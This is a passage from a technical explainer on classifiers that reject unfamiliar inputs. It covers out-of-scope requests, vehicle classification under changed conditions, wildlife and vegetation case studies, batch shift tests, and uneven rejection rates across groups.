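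The correction from the section on thresholds adjusts the outlier output for this difference. The odds of an outlier are 1,000/4,500 in the test and 100/15,000 in training, so the correction multiplies the outlier output's odds by about 33. At the test's share of outliers, an uncorrected output of 0.03 therefore means an even chance that the request is an outlier. A network that rejects a request only when the outlier class has the largest output will miss many outliers for which that output is raised but not the largest.

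The comparison shows that a builder should correct the outlier output for the expected share, or choose a cut-off for it on validation data, before deciding that an outlier class does not work. It does not show that a corrected outlier class would have beaten the threshold. The correction assumes accurate probabilities, and 100 examples are few for learning what 1,000 varied requests have in common. The 18% share is also artificial, and users of a real assistant may ask for things it cannot do far more or less often. Costache and colleagues point out that the difficulty of estimating this share makes a threshold hard to set.

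BERT dates from 2018, and newer language models may do much better on these requests. The data set is also public and old enough that its requests could be in those models' training data, so a final test should use newly written out-of-scope requests.

### Familiar vehicles on unfamiliar roads

Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, tested a classifier on known classes under changed conditions, whereas the cases so far involve new classes. The classifier sorts vehicles that overtake cyclists into six body types, because SUVs and large vans tend to injure cyclists more severely than ordinary cars.

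A general object detector finds the vehicle in a video frame, and a vision transformer then classifies the cropped image. If the largest softmax output is below a confidence threshold of 0.60, the system returns "unknown". It has no outlier class or noise cluster, and it doesn't measure distance from the training data.

Padmanaban and Feng first tested the system on 3,805 overtaking events filmed on a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on two days in October 2022. They then used the same network and threshold on 311 events that an instrumented research bicycle had recorded elsewhere in the summer of 2023. The table lists wrong labels separately from "unknown" results, with counts taken from the study's confusion matrices.

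| Vehicle | Events, Ann Arbor | Wrong label | Unknown | Events, new places | Wrong label | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 1,416 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 126 | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| SUV | 1,984 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 123 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Pickup truck | 217 | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Minivan | 126 | 6.3% | 2.4% | 16 | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Large van | 52 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 9 | 0% | 11.1% |
| Commercial truck | 10 | 30.0% | 0% | 10 | 0% | 0% |
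| All | 3,805 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 311 | 5.5% | 5.8% |

The share of correct labels fell from 94% to 89%. The most striking change was in minivans, where the system returned "unknown" for 3 of 126 (2.4%) in Ann Arbor and 4 of 16 (25.0%) at the new places.

Four vehicles are too few to say how large the increase is. A 95% confidence interval for the rate at the new places runs from 7% to 52%. If the true rate were the same in both settings, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur in about 0.3% of samples, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But minivans were singled out because they changed the most of six classes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 0.3% figure implies.

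### Whether the confidence threshold worked

The share of minivans labelled correctly fell by 35 points. Abstentions account for 23 of those points, and wrong labels, which rose from 6.3% (8 of 126) to 18.8% (3 of 16), account for the other 12. These counts only partly support Padmanaban and Feng, who attribute the worse result almost entirely to abstention and conclude that the threshold worked as intended by turning uncertainty into "unknown" instead of silent errors.

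Across all six classes, the rate of wrong labels rose about as much as the rate of abstentions. In Ann Arbor, the system failed to label 234 vehicles correctly and returned "unknown" for 118 of them (50%). At the new places, it failed on 35 and returned "unknown" for 18 (51%). The threshold flagged a larger share of vehicles under the new conditions, but about the same share of failures. Accuracy on the vehicles that received a label fell from 96.9% to 94.2%.

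The classifier labelled ten of the 126 passenger cars at the new places as SUVs with an output of at least 0.60. For a study of injury risk, this mistake matters more than a missing label because it counts dangerous vehicles that were not there. Raising the threshold might remove some of these errors but would leave more vehicles unlabelled.

Padmanaban and Feng trained the network on every image they had assembled, which left no validation data for setting the threshold, and they used 0.60 for all six classes. In Ann Arbor, the rate of "unknown" ranged from 0% for commercial trucks to 5.5% for passenger cars, which shows that the single threshold affected the classes differently. Held-out examples of each class would have allowed separate thresholds.

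The Ann Arbor result may also overstate the network's performance. Of the 16,581 training images, 1,918 came from footage of the same street, and the researchers selected them by matching detections to recorded overtaking events. If some of those events were also in the test, the network was tested on vehicles from its training images. Part of the difference between the two settings would then come from this overlap rather than from the change of camera and road. Training on one day's footage and testing on the other's would rule this out.

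The study does not test new classes. The researchers removed 69 of the 3,874 events recorded in Ann Arbor because the vehicle was a bus, a motorcycle or something else outside the six types. The detector is meant to recognise buses and motorcycles before the second network sees them, but the other removed vehicles would have made a small, realistic set of outliers. The researchers also excluded vehicles that people found hard to identify or could barely see, so the rate of "unknown" would probably be higher in routine use.

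### New classes compared with changed conditions

The forest pixels in Haridwar belonged to none of the known classes, so low membership in every class was the best possible answer. "Unknown" was only the second-best answer for a minivan, because the classifier already had a correct label for it. More training images from other roads might let the classifier label the minivan correctly, but labeling the forest pixels correctly requires adding a new class.

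The vehicle study also illustrates why the total rejection rate is a poor guide to the share of outliers. The rate of "unknown" rose from 3.1% to 5.8%, although every vehicle in the test belonged to a known class.

The evidence on new classes is stronger in some respects than the evidence on changed conditions. Any labelled collection can supply a new-class test, as in Haridwar. Testing changed conditions requires correctly labelled data from another place or time. Those labels are expensive, which is why the vehicle result for minivans depends on 16 events. Anyone planning to use a classifier at several sites should spend part of the labelling budget on the rarest known classes at each new site.

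The land-cover and vegetation studies suggest that protecting against new classes often reduces accuracy on known ones. In Haridwar, the methods with the smallest errors when some classes were missing were the least accurate when all were present, and noise clustering in Catalonia risked leaving too many plots unclassified. Changed conditions reduce accuracy on known classes further. A threshold strict enough to reject most unfamiliar vehicles on one street could reject many ordinary minivans on another, and a test on new classes alone would not reveal this.

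## Reviewing rejected inputs and adding new classes

The forest pixels in Haridwar and the minivans on unfamiliar roads needed different fixes, but a rejection looks the same in both cases, so someone has to examine the rejected inputs to find out which fix applies.

### Sorting a sample of rejections

A reviewer who cannot label every rejected input should label a random sample, because the most striking rejections are rarely typical. The table lists what the sample may contain.

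| Finding | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A class absent from training | A species new to the area | Collect examples and add the class, or keep rejecting it |
| A known class under changed conditions | A minivan filmed by a new camera | Add labelled examples from the new conditions, retrain and reset the threshold |
| Faulty data | A black image from a covered lens | Repair the sensor or software, and keep the data out of training |
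| An ordinary or ambiguous member of a known class | A plot between two vegetation types | Let an expert label it |

When outliers are rare, most of the sample may fall in the last row.

Some missing classes should not be added because they fall outside the classifier's intended use. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. The detector should always reject Chinese signs, but a rare European sign is within its intended use, so the developers need more images of it.

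Automatic checks can remove some faulty data before a person sees it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes rules under which one column of a table determines another. If a device's serial number determines its location, for example, a record that pairs a known serial number with the wrong location is faulty. Retraining on such records could teach the classifier to accept the fault.

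### Why accepted inputs need checking

Reviewing only rejected inputs misses the outliers that the classifier accepted. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) checked both the accepted and the rejected images. Their network identifies animals in photographs from motion-activated cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. It accepts images whose energy score indicates confidence and sends the rest to people.

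The network sent 21.3% of 623,333 new images to people. Two experts then checked 1,000 randomly chosen accepted images and agreed with 88.6% of the labels, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way. At that rate, about 56,000 of the 490,000 accepted images have a wrong label, and reviewing the rejected images would have found none of them.

The new images included two species absent from training: leopards, which had returned to the park on their own, and African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced. The network flagged 4 of 5 leopard images and 20 of 24 wild dog images, and assigned the other five to known categories. A random check of 1,000 accepted images has only a 1% chance of including any of those five, so random checks can measure common errors but are unlikely to find rare new classes. Once a reviewer has found one leopard among the rejected images, searching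 the accepted images for similar features is a better way to find the others.

Errors among accepted images also carry over into the next model, because Miao and colleagues retrain the network on its own confident labels as well as on human ones. If the network confidently labels a leopard as another species, the image becomes a training example of that species. The researchers recommend repeating the random check at each update.

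An earlier experiment updated the network from 26 to 41 categories. Before the update, the network had been trained with 14 other rare categories as outliers. It flagged 90.1% of new images from those categories, but only 75.7% of images from the 15 categories not used in its training at all. People labelled the flagged images, and the updated network reached an average accuracy of 77.2% across the 41 categories, compared with 75.8% for a network retrained on human labels for every new image. The updated network also used a method for balancing common and rare species, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labelling fewer images.

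### New vegetation types from rejected plots

New Zealand's vegetation survey shows how rejected inputs can become classes. An earlier study had used 1,177 plots on a regular grid to define 24 broad types of forest and shrubland, called alliances. The grid contained too few plots of rare forests to define them. Wiser and De Cáceres (2013), in *Updating vegetation classifications*, therefore added 4,574 plots, chosen from 12,374 in a national databank, for a total of 5,751. The databank plots came from many separate projects, and some regions had far more than others, so the selection was made to cover the country and its range of vegetation more evenly.

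They used noise clustering with a three-way rule:

- a plot with a membership of at least 0.5 in one type is assigned to it;
- a plot with a membership of at least 0.5 in the noise cluster is unassigned;
- any other plot is transitional.

They set δ to 0.83 for alliances and 0.75 for associations, which are narrower types. On this scale, plots with no species in common are 1.41 apart. They expected many transitional plots, so they chose a low fuzziness exponent, m = 1.1, to limit the number. The table applies the rule for alliances to three imaginary plots. It assumes there are 17 types and that every type not listed is 1.2 away from the plot.

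| Distance to nearby types | Membership in those types | Noise membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Assigned |
| 0.80 and 0.82 | 0.48 and 0.29 | 0.23 | Transitional |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.83 | Unassigned |

With m = 2, the first plot would have a membership of only 0.12 in its nearest type, so it would count as transitional under the fixed cut-off of 0.5.

The update had four steps:

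1. Wiser and De Cáceres calculated a centre for each old alliance. They dropped seven of the 24 because each had 20 or fewer plots and those plots varied widely.
2. They applied the rule to all 5,751 plots using the 17 remaining alliances, which left 1,771 plots (30.8%) unassigned.
3. They clustered the unassigned plots with the 17 old centres fixed, and tried every number of new alliances from 1 to 25. Fixing the old centres preserved the established types and pushed the new ones towards vegetation that the old types did not cover.
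4. They recalculated the memberships of all the plots and chose how many new alliances to keep.

Adding more than 14 new alliances mostly changed plots from unassigned to transitional. Wiser and De Cáceres chose 12 new alliances because 13 or 14 would have left some alliances with no associations. They also defined 79 associations.

The final classification covered 13,551 plots, including those left out of the earlier selection.

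| Plots | Number | Assigned | Transitional | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to define the types | 5,751 | 54.1% | 26.3% | 19.5% |
| Left out of the selection | 7,800 | 68.9% | 24.8% | 6.3% |
| All | 13,551 | 62.7% | 25.5% | 11.9% |

The drop in unassigned plots from 30.8% to 11.9% overstates the effect of the new alliances, because the two figures describe different sets of plots. On the same 5,751 plots, the unassigned share fell to 19.5%.

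Each new alliance covers less than 121,000 hectares, while the smallest original one covers 144,000. Older maps showed four rare forest classes that the grid survey had missed, and the new types at least partly matched three of them. The fourth, in which kauri trees grow with southern beeches, had only two usable plots. The databank held 101 plots with both trees, but their surveyors had recorded plant abundance in an incompatible form.

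### What the unassigned plots had in common

Wiser and De Cáceres found that the unassigned plots in the noise cluster were at a lower average elevation than the rest (468 metres compared with 547) and had a shorter canopy (9.1 metres compared with 16.2). Both differences are consistent with known gaps in the data. Most databank plots are on public land, which is largely mountainous, and shrubland makes up about 30% of the country's native woody vegetation by area but only 13% of the plots in the analysis.

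However, sampling gaps do not explain all the unassigned plots. Wiser and De Cáceres divided the country into squares and found that more fully sampled squares tended to have a smaller share of unassigned plots, but the correlation was only −0.16. They suggest that in shrubland growing back after disturbance, the same combination of plants may rarely recur because it depends on the site's history and on which seeds happen to arrive. If so, sampling more plots would not reveal a stable type. De Cáceres and Wiser note that only more data can show whether an unusual plot is truly rare or just under-sampled.

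Developers in other fields can make the same comparison before paying for labels, using whatever the system records with each input, such as the site, device or time of day.

### Extending the classes again

In *Expanding an existing classification of New Zealand vegetation to include non-forested vegetation*, Wiser, Thomson and De Cáceres (2015) found that 505 of 6,362 new plots fitted existing woody types. The other 5,857 plots yielded 25 more alliances and 56 more associations, and 32% of these plots remained outliers at the alliance level. The researchers had expected the outliers to come mainly from dry sites full of introduced species, but the outlier sites were wetter and less invaded than those of the classified plots. An explanation for one set of rejections may therefore not hold for the next.

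The new surveys had measured plant abundance in several ways, so the researchers converted every record to ranks. This changed the distances, and they reset δ to 0.84 for alliances and 0.76 for associations to keep memberships close to the old ones. As a check, they classified 121 plots that surveyors had recorded by two methods, and 79% had the same result with both.

*New Zealand's plot-based classification of vegetation* (Wiser and De Cáceres, 2018) describes a system of 54 alliances and 135 associations that researchers were using in work often commissioned by government agencies. In *Integrating plot-based and remotely sensed data to map vegetation types*, Wiser, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) surveyed 205 plots in Warawara Forest in the far north. Only 45 fitted any of the classification's 79 woody associations, and the researchers defined two new associations from 147 of the others.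 A high rejection rate at a new site can therefore come from a few missing classes that are common there.

Adding a class can change the labels of old inputs even when the old centres stay fixed. When De Cáceres and Wiser added a third group to their wetland example, two of the 31 original plots moved into it. A builder should therefore repeat the tests on the old classes after each addition. If the classifier has a trained outlier class, the builder must also remove examples of the new class from the training outliers.

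### An alarm from the rejection rate

Between reviews, the rejection rate can give an early warning. Suppose a system usually rejects 5% of its inputs and then rejects 80 of the next 1,000. The expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9, so 80 is about 4.4 standard deviations above the expected number. If the inputs are independent, the chance of 80 or more rejections at the usual rate is roughly 1 in 30,000.

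The inputs may not be independent. If a camera takes bursts of ten nearly identical images, the system may accept or reject each burst as a whole. The standard deviation is then 21.8, and 80 rejections are only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected number. A builder should count bursts instead of images, or measure how much the rejection rate varied across past batches.

If the rise is real, any one of the changes in the table could have caused it. The first row assumes the system rejects 70% of outliers. The second assumes normally distributed scores, and the last uses the earlier example of a narrow class and a wide class that share one threshold.

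| Cause | Change that gives about 80 rejections |
|---|---|
| New class | 46 of the 1,000 inputs belong to it |
| Changed conditions | Every known-class score rises by 0.24 standard deviations |
| Fault | A covered camera sends 32 black images |
| Different mix of known classes | The wide class grows from 50% to 81% of inputs |

A reviewer could usually tell these causes apart by looking at the 80 rejected inputs. Black images from one device are obvious, and a new class would account for about 32 of the 80. Changed conditions would also raise the scores of accepted inputs. A different mix of classes would change the counts of predicted classes and might need no repair.

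A system that tests every batch will sometimes raise an alarm by chance, and some real shifts do no harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses both problems by testing whether the model's average loss has risen above its level before deployment, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

### Testing a batch instead of an input

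A detector judges whether one input belongs to a known class, while a batch test checks whether a group of recent inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference group, and the two can disagree. Suppose the scores of known-class inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and new conditions raise them all by 0.5. A threshold that used to reject 5% of these inputs now rejects 13%, and the AUROC between old and new inputs is only 0.64. But the average of 64 scores has a standard deviation of 1/8, so the same shift moves it by four standard deviations. A batch test would almost certainly detect the change, although it could not identify which inputs to reject. In contrast, one fox among 1,000 cats and dogs barely changes the batch, but a good detector would reject the fox.

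In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared batch tests on several data sets and kinds of shift. The best approach applied two-sample tests, which compare two groups of data, to the outputs of an already trained classifier. Rabanser and colleagues also trained models to distinguish old data from new, which helped to describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful. A reviewer could use these models to choose which inputs to look at.

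Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared batch tests with single-image scores. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only the classes shared by all three, so the shift came from changed conditions rather than new classes. On the UCMerced collection, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for a ResNet-18 network and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer.

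The batch tests used windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. The detection rate, which is the share of shifted windows in which a test found a significant change, generally rose with window size. With ResNet-18 and UCMerced, the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, had a consistently high rate even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares the shares of two distributions' data in each range of values, had a low rate with small windows. Judging a test also requires knowing the share of unshifted windows it flags, because a test that flagged every window would detect every shift.

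The table gives results for single images with the same network and collection.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 ms |
| Largest class score | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.7 ms |

An FPR95 above 80% is less of a problem than it looks, because the network still labelled 84.4% of these images correctly and rejecting most of them would have discarded correct labels. The scores could also be used in a batch test. If they were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.773 would mean a shift of 1.06 standard deviations, and the average of 16 scores would shift by more than four of its own standard deviations. Much of the advantage of batch tests may therefore come from combining images.

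That advantage comes with a delay, because the detector must wait for a window of images to fill. Almansour and Tonguz timed only the detector's computation, not this wait. The computation time varied between software libraries even for the same test. At one image per second, a window of 64 takes about a minute to fill, which may be too long for a drone but hardly matters for a yearly vegetation survey.

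Batch tests also miss risks that existed from the start. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points out that a test can correctly detect no shift while most of the danger comes from rare inputs that the training data barely covered. Classifiers therefore still need single-input rejection and labelled samples, even when every batch looks normal.

### The cost of review

Miao and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about 200 working days to label a million images. At that speed, labeling all 623,333 new images would have taken about 125 days, and labeling the 21.3% that the network rejected would take about 27, if they are no harder than average. Checking 1,000 accepted images would take about a fifth of a day, so time is a weak reason to skip that check.

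When experts cannot review every rejection, they need a larger sample to find rarer classes. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a class that makes up 1% of rejections. Collecting 20 examples of that class would take about 2,000 reviews. Clustering the rejections first and labelling a few from each cluster can reduce the work if the features separate the new class.

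Good–Turing estimation, on which *Blind-Spot Mass* builds, can help decide when to stop reviewing rejected inputs. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next input is of a new kind as the share of inputs so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 200 reviewed rejections include 12 kinds that appeared once, the next rejection has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

### When rejections fall on one group

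A classifier can have a normal overall rejection rate and still serve a small group of users poorly. Suppose a system receives 9,000 inputs from one group and 1,000 from another, and rejects 3% of the first and 23% of the second. The overall rate is 5%, but nearly half of the rejections come from the second group, which supplies only a tenth of the inputs. If that group's rejected inputs belong to known classes, the classifier has too little training data for them, and labeling them outliers hides this.

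*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that rejecting uncertain inputs can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as average accuracy improves. Rejection could still work well for models that were equally accurate for every group before any inputs were rejected. The study measured only accuracy on accepted inputs and left the harm from unequal rejection rates for later work. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. In its model, when the system rejects an input, a person decides without the system's prediction, so members of those groups get the system's help less often.

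The same thing can happen to rare classes. In the Gorongosa data, a conventional network whose training set included 17,938 images of waterbuck and 41 of servals labelled 88.8% of waterbuck correctly, but only 60% of servals. Sending uncertain servals to an expert avoids some errors, but the network will keep rejecting servals if nobody adds the expert's labels to the training data.

Reviewers should therefore record rejection rates and accuracy on accepted inputs for each group, site and known class. A group with few inputs needs its own sample. In the example above, a random sample of 200 from all inputs would include only about 20 from the smaller group, and four or five of those would be rejections.
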